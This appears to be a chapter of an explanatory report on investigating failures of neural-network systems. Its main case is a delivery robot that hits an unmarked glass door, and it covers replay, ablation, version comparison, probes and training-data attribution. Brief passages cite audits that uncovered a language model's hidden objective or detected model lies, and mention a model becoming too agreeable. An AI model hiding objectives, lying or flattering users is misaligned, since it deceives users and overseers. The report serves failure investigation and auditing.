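4. After a failure, an investigator checks the signature and computes the hashes of the preserved files again. If they match, these are the files listed in the receipt.

The receipt identifies the files but cannot restore them, so the provider also has to keep the old versions. The receipt has to cover more than the model. Anthropic's word-selection fault was in the server software, so a receipt that named only the model would have been the same for good and bad answers.

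A valid signature proves only what the provider's server reported. If the server loads the wrong settings but signs the intended ones, the receipt will list settings that were not used to produce the answer. The server should therefore compute the hashes from what it has loaded. Outsiders who do not trust the provider would need an independent auditor, or hardware that checks the software, to confirm that the server does this.

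### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs for at least six months |
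| 26 | The deployer keeps its logs for at least six months, and informs the provider and the authorities of a serious incident |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities |

*EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) explains that the six-month minimum for keeping logs is in Articles 19 and 26. Under the general requirements of Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, logs should help to identify risks and monitor the system. Those requirements do not specify whether a log must include the full inputs or the model version, so a provider might comply and still be unable to repeat the calculation that caused a failure.

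According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons.

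The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 but not Article 73, which requires serious incidents to be reported. That duty has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions defining them do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

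These rules will not cover many systems. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cars and aircraft follow their own laws, and the amendment moved machinery, including many robots, into the same group. The European Commission must add matching requirements on logs and incident reports to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

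The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to keep data. This power covers many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it cannot bring back logs that have already expired.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules require vehicles to carry data recorders, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. They will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The United States does not take part in the agreement behind the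 rules, so they would not bind Waymo or Tesla there.

A correction to the draft from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, this would have covered everything from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. But a recorder that responds only to collisions or hard braking would keep no images when a Waymo car drives slowly past a stopped school bus, because the car does neither.

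Badly chosen triggers also save the wrong moments. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden braking and a vehicle's last stop are unreliable signs of a crash. These two associations of vehicle makers and suppliers have an interest in lighter requirements, but the robot's 98 false alarms illustrate the same problem.

### Setting a retention period

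Keeping records longer preserves more evidence about failures, but also more information about people who had nothing to do with them. The robot's cameras may film everyone who works in a kitchen, and conversations with a language model can contain medical or financial details. Text takes up little space. If a request and its answer average 40 kilobytes, a service with a million requests a day fills 7.3 TB in six months, about a ninth of what one robot's images need. For such a service, privacy is a stronger reason than storage cost to delete data early.

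The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so its six-month minimum for logs does not allow a company to keep every conversation indefinitely. Removing personal details is only a partial solution, because a network given an image with blurred faces is not processing the original input. A service can also store only a hash of each conversation while the user keeps the text. If the user later complains and submits the text, the service can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it, but without a complaint it has no text to examine.

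For the robot, a reasonable plan is to keep exact images for 30 days, compressed video for six months, and commands, scores, versions and human actions for several years. This costs about $260 a month instead of $1,300. Only a few people should have access to the images. When someone reports harm, staff should immediately copy the relevant recordings to storage without automatic deletion, along with some from ordinary runs for comparison. If failures are often discovered only after the exact images have been deleted, the operator should keep them longer.

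## Investigating a failure after it has happened

Suppose a robot that delivers parcels in an office building drives into a closed glass door and cracks it. A neural network steers the robot by reading the camera images ten times a second and randomly picking one of the more probable paths. The monitor raised no alarm. The manufacturer has to find out why the robot hit the door and whether its other robots will do the same.

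### Preserving the evidence and building a timeline

The investigators first switch off automatic deletion and updates, which could alter the evidence. They then copy the recordings, weights, software and settings, and store a hash of each copy so they can later prove nobody has changed it. They also photograph the door from the robot's height at the same time the next day, before a glazier replaces it.

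They then put the events in order, including those outside the robot.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | Cleaners remove a row of stickers from the glass | Cleaning company |
| Tuesday, 22:00 | The robot installs version 7 of its network | Update log |
| Wednesday, 16:42:03 | The robot turns towards the door, with low sun behind the glass | Position log, camera |
| 16:42:05.5 | The door is 3 metres ahead, and the planned path leads through it | Stored plans |
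| 16:42:08 | The bumper registers a collision | Bumper log |

The remaining possible causes are the missing stickers, the new version and the glare. The timing of the update, the night before the crash, is a reason to suspect it but doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

### Replaying the failure

The investigators feed the stored images to the preserved copy of the network. If the robot recorded its random seed, the copy should plan the same path through the door, which would confirm that it behaves like the system that crashed. Without the seed, most replays may avoid the door.

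Suppose 2% of replays repeat the failure. The chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Ten replays give only an 18% chance of reproducing the failure, so an engineer who sees nothing in ten tries has learned very little. A 95% chance takes 149 replays, or about five hours with a real robot at two minutes per trial. If the investigators only need the network's response to one stored image, they can quickly sample 10,000 paths and expect about 200 to lead through the glass.

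As in shadow running, the stored images don't show where a different path would have led, so the investigators need a simulator or a real corridor to find out.

Chance can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied this with software agents that handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated shop. After an agent failed, a second language model diagnosed the failure by naming one step and proposing a different action for it. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the agent continue from there, in five separate runs. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action.

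When the researchers restarted runs from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. In one case, a proposed correction failed in all five attempts, while the original action succeeded in three of five. Anyone who tests a correction should therefore compare its success rate with that of a placebo, meaning a replay with nothing changed.

### Changing one factor at a time

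Next, the investigators edit the stored image. They paint the stickers back onto the glass, remove the glare, or do both, and draw 10,000 paths each time. The results might look like this:

| Stickers | Glare | Paths through the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Present | 200 |
| Missing | Removed | 30 |
| Restored | Present | 0 |
| Restored | Removed | 0 |

Removing the glare prevents 85% of the bad paths, and restoring the stickers prevents all of them. These shares add up to more than 100% because either change can prevent the same bad path, so the crash can't be divided into percentages caused by each factor. With only the first two rows, the investigators might have blamed the sun and fitted a filter to the camera, so they should test combinations as well as single changes. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) similarly attribute the wrong predictions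 of networks in general to a combination of structure, input data and interactions among neurons.

An edit can also affect the network in unintended ways, for example because painted stickers have unnaturally sharp edges. As a control, the investigators paint the same stickers on the wall beside the door. If about 200 paths still lead through the glass, the edges did not cause the difference. The investigators should then repeat the test with real stickers on a real door.

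Editing inputs gives the most direct evidence of what the network responds to, but only for the scenes tested. Software can search for informative edits automatically. Vares and Johnson describe one such tool, Py-Holmes, but its evaluation was limited and used handwritten digits, which are very different from a robot's camera images.

### Comparing versions

To test whether the update was responsible, the investigators run version 6 on the same image. If 190 of its 10,000 planned paths go through the glass, compared with 200 for version 7, the difference could easily be due to chance. In that case the update wasn't responsible, because the older version would have been about as likely to crash.

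If version 6 had planned no such paths, the investigators would need to find out which change caused the failure. Suppose the update contained 16 changes. They could build a version with half of them, test it, and keep halving the list, which takes four tests if a single change is responsible. But at a 2% failure rate, 149 replays leave a 5% chance of missing the failure in a faulty version, and the chance of at least one such mistake over four tests can reach 19%. With 228 replays per test, that chance falls to about 4%, but the four tests could take about 30 hours on a real robot. Halving the list can also fail if the problem needs several changes together, which OpenAI suspected was the case when its model became too agreeable.

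Researchers also compare the two networks directly, a technique called model diffing. One method subtracts the old weights from the new ones in each layer and calculates the directions in which the update changed the layer's output most. It then looks for inputs that strongly activate those directions. The comparison can suggest what to test, but a difference between the versions may be unrelated to the failure.

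The evidence on these methods is hard to compare because researchers scored them differently. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they scored the weight method by the share of suspicious inputs it caught, and another method by how well a language model could describe the change. Some reported differences between models may also come from the comparison method itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment where changing one formula in the comparison eliminated all the features that had seemed exclusive to one model.

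A simple safeguard is to run the method on two identical copies of a model, where it should find no differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports few false positives overall in such a test. Investigators can also start by comparing behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two versions behave differently did about as well as a method based on internal features.

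### Searching past records

The edited images suggest that unmarked glass is dangerous, so the investigators search the records of all their robots for similar events. A search for collisions might find nothing, because people usually press the stop button first. The investigators therefore look for emergency stops in front of glass doors and also count the approaches that went well.

| | Approaches | Emergency stops | Rate |
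|---|---|---|---|
| Glass with stickers | 40,000 | 2 | 0.005% |
| Glass without stickers | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

Four of the six stops at unmarked glass happened in low sun, which fits the replays. All six were in a building that has never had stickers. Staff there had reported the stops, and the manufacturer had closed each report with the note "stopped by user".

The investigators need the successful approaches as much as the eight stops, because the stops alone would not show whether unmarked doors are dangerous or merely common. They also chose this pattern after seeing the crash, and anyone who searches enough records will find some pattern by chance. But the evidence is stronger here because the edited images had pointed to the stickers before the search began.

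### Looking inside the network

The investigators now know what the network responds to, but not why it fails to detect unmarked glass. There are three possible causes, each of which would require a different repair: the camera may not show the glass clearly enough, the network may lose the information in its early layers, or its later layers may not use it.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell which part of an image classifier caused a mistake: the encoder, which turns pixels into a list of features, or the head, which turns those features into a class. The method uses a learned formula to translate the encoder's features into those of CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. Suppose the classifier mislabels a photograph of a truck. If CLIP recognises the truck in the photograph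 but not in the translated features, the encoder has probably lost information about it, but if CLIP recognises the truck in both, the head is probably at fault.

In Hu and colleagues' classifier, about 40% of misclassifications came from the encoder and 60% from the head. They counted an image as an encoder error when both the encoder and the head were wrong. The method only works if the translation is accurate and CLIP classifies the image correctly. The results cover a single classifier with ten classes, so an investigator should not expect the same split in a robot.

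A more common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one fact from a network's activations. A probe might detect unmarked glass from the robot's activations with 95% accuracy. That would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it when planning a path. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information. To test whether the network uses the information about the glass, the investigators can change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the planned path changes.

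### Tracing a failure to the training data

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that contributed most to an output. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of example z on output q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here g_z lists how much a small change to each weight would alter the network's error on example z, and g_q does the same for output q. H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. The influence is high if changing the weights to fit z better would also make q more likely. For large networks, H is too big to calculate, so existing methods approximate it.

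*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested whether these methods find the right examples. It compared a language model trained on the full text with a second model trained without any of the sentences that had a certain property. If only the first model could answer a question, the removed sentences had to be responsible. The paper then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence were among those removed.

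| What the model had learned | Correct sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "there are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | Up to 35% |

A simple word search did better than the influence functions on "himself" and "herself", finding correct sentences every time. Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion words or parts of words, so the results may differ for larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions can lead people to blame the wrong data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

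Retraining can confirm that influence scores identify the training examples that contribute to a failure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models trained on high-scoring examples misbehaved more often, and those trained on low-scoring examples less often. But the researchers could not work out what made the high-scoring examples so harmful.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each human demonstration used to train a robot contributed to its success or failure. The method estimates how each demonstrated movement influenced each movement in a set of recorded runs, then adds up these influences, counting them as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed. In simulation, robots trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by this method, could match the best published results. The method can also expose misleading coincidences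 in the training data.

Attribution would be of limited help with the glass door, because it ranks the examples a network was trained on and the problem is probably that some examples were missing. If every glass door in the demonstrations had stickers, no single demonstration caused the failure. The investigators can check this by searching the demonstrations for unmarked glass. To confirm the explanation, they can add demonstrations with unmarked glass and retrain the network.

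### Trigger, weakness and omission

The investigation found three reasons why the robot hit the door. The removal of the stickers, together with the low sun, triggered the collision. The network was vulnerable because it recognises glass doors mainly by their stickers. The organisation had tested only marked doors and had closed six reports without watching the videos.

Each answer leads to a different remedy. New stickers make one door safe, while retraining may make all unmarked glass safer. Requiring someone to watch the video after every emergency stop could also reveal failures unrelated to glass.

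An investigation should look beyond the trigger, which can seem like enough of an explanation because it is close to the crash and often someone else's doing. The cleaners removed the stickers, but they had no reason to think that a robot depended on them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends asking whether a company used the system for something it wasn't designed for, or ignored warnings from earlier tests. Its model is aviation, where investigators routinely examine maintenance schedules, training and communication as well as the technical fault. The NTSB took the same approach to the Uber crash.

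### Testing the repair

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network with demonstrations of unmarked doors and calls it version 8. If 149 replays of the crash then produce no failure, the rule of three only shows that the failure rate is below 2%, and the rate was 2% before the repair. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 replays without a failure.

All of those replays use the same door. The network could have learned to recognise that corridor, so the manufacturer also has to test other unmarked doors, at different times of day. If the robot approaches 300 different doors without a collision, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for doors like these is below 1%.

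Repairing a network can also reduce its accuracy in other situations, as Vares and Johnson note. For example, a robot that has learned to stop for glass it can barely detect may also stop at open doorways. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the robot's ordinary tests and retest its monitor with the repaired network. Vares and Johnson also note that there is no standard benchmark for comparing repair methods.

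### What investigators can conclude with less access

The manufacturer has the network, the training data and all the recordings. Other people may need to investigate the same crash with much less.

| Investigator | Access | What the investigator can show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Everything | The network depends on stickers, probably because every door in its training data had them |
| Company renting the robot | Logs, images and stored plans, but no weights | The robot planned a path through the door, and its camera and brakes worked |
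| Insurer of the building | Security video and a robot of the same type | Such robots hit unmarked doors more often than marked ones, if the version is the same |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who compare these levels of access, suggest grading each claim in a report separately. In their example of the financial assistant, the supplier's finding receives high confidence, the firm's medium and the regulator's low. They also advise treating attribution, weight comparison and probes as indicators of a cause rather than automatic proof.

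Access mainly determines which questions an investigator can answer, and high access does not make every answer reliable. If the insurer runs 1,000 trials with stickers and 1,000 without, it can be more confident that the stickers matter than the manufacturer could be from influence scores. But it can't show how the dependence arose. It also has to prove that the robot in its trials runs the same software as the one that crashed, which may be impossible after an update.

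Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps in three kinds of audit. In estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more test queries and computing power helped more than access to the network's internals. In detecting whether a company had replaced the network's real answers, internal access was decisive. In detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which auditors had to discover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only send the model questions failed.

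For simpler networks, querying the network may be enough to investigate a failure. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited networks that make medical predictions, using only their answers to its queries. It correctly described patterns that the researchers had planted. But it reported the networks' random noise and accidents of training just as accurately, so someone still had to decide which findings mattered.

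An investigator's access can also be limited by agreement. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices conducting the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The lack of findings on other questions is therefore not reassuring.

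### Is investigation the only possible diagnosis?

Engineers may have to wait for some failures to happen before they can diagnose them, for three reasons. Nobody can list all the ways a network might fail. Some failures are invisible until the true outcomes are known. And nobody can read the rule a network follows from its weights, so nobody can find the mistake by inspecting them.

Nobody can list every failure, but engineers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of test runs. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the probability that the next run shows a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

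*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a betting test that developers can check after every run. Suppose developers want to show that the probability of a run revealing a new kind of failure is below 1%. In the simplest version with the highest stake, the evidence starts at 1. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies it by 1.01, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.01. After about 300 runs in a row without a new kind of failure, the evidence reaches 20, which is enough for 95% confidence. The full method needs more runs because it spreads its bets over many stakes and starting points.

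The result applies only if the test runs resemble deployment conditions, or if the developers know how the two differ and correct for it. Someone also has to recognise the failures, though an imperfect automatic judge can do part of this work. If all the robot's test buildings had stickers on their doors, the method could give a very low probability of new failures even though the robot would hit unmarked doors in low sun.

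Engineers can also prevent failures without first listing them. The single requirement "never touch an obstacle" covers glass with and without stickers. Proving that the robot meets it would require a realistic model of what the camera sees, which is hard to obtain for glass. But an ultrasonic sensor that stops the robot in front of any solid surface could have prevented the crash, even if nobody had thought about stickers.

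The premise about outcomes is also true for some failures. No monitor without labels could have detected the hospital's failing predictions, but phoning a random sample of patients could reveal the failure, though not its cause. The robot's outcome is known almost immediately, when the bumper touches the door, which is too late to prevent that collision but soon enough to prevent one with the next door.

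Nobody can yet read a large network's weights and produce a complete account of its behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and describe a gap between what networks can do and what people understand about how they do it, which may widen as networks grow. Researchers can find some of the rules a network has learned before release, as the team that discovered the hidden objective did, but that team had been told that such an objective might exist.

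This last premise also counts against the argument's conclusion, because the weights are as hard to read after a crash as before it. But the crash gives investigators a specific input on which the network went wrong. They can then ask what would have to change for the network to get it right, which is a much easier question than what might be wrong with the network in general.

An explanation usually has to wait for a failure, but that failure can happen in a test instead of in service. For the taxiing aircraft, a simulator was enough to reveal the network's afternoon failures. A tester could have found the robot's problem the same way, by removing the stickers from a simulated door.

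### Detecting, containing and explaining

The argument seems stronger than it is because "diagnosis" can mean either noticing that something is wrong or knowing why. The robot's bumper detected the failure at 16:42:08. That evening, the manufacturer could have contained it by limiting all its robots to a crawl near glass doors, without knowing anything about stickers. Finding the explanation might take weeks, but it would let the manufacturer lift the limit at marked doors and repair the network.

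Containing a failure without knowing its cause is often the right choice, as it was for Anthropic's word-selection fault on Sonnet 4. But a measure chosen this way may not address the cause. If the manufacturer had suspected the update and gone back to version 6, the robots would have kept hitting unmarked doors at about the same rate.

A model that is good at explaining failures is not necessarily good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also let language models watch the agents' runs as they happened and replace one action before it took effect. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate of 62 failing runs by 45 points when it saw each complete run and knew that the run had failed. When it had to intervene during the same runs, without knowing how they would end, the gain was 31 points. It often stepped in too early, and the agent made the mistake later. The other three models tested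 in both roles showed no clear difference.

An investigation does not always explain the failure. Canale and Soulis started with 124 failed runs, but only 78 of the tasks failed again in at least one of two new attempts, and only 62 of these failures, half the original number, were stable enough in replays to study. On those 62, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, but all 13 failed to correct the same five. Even a correction that works may not reveal the original cause, because a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

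The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had a complete record of every step and could restore the simulated shop exactly. Investigators of a real crash may no longer have the images, the seed or the door. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) describes a similar problem with everyday faults. People who maintain networks said in interviews that their tools often help them notice a fault but not understand its cause. The study included only four interviews, so this is an indication at most.

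Sometimes an investigation cannot decide between two explanations. If the robot had overwritten its images, the manufacturer might never learn whether the stickers or the update mattered more. It could still use the other logs to rule out a broken camera or failed brakes, and test the effects of the stickers and the update on a new door. If those tests did not settle the question, it should report both explanations and keep the speed limit at every glass door.
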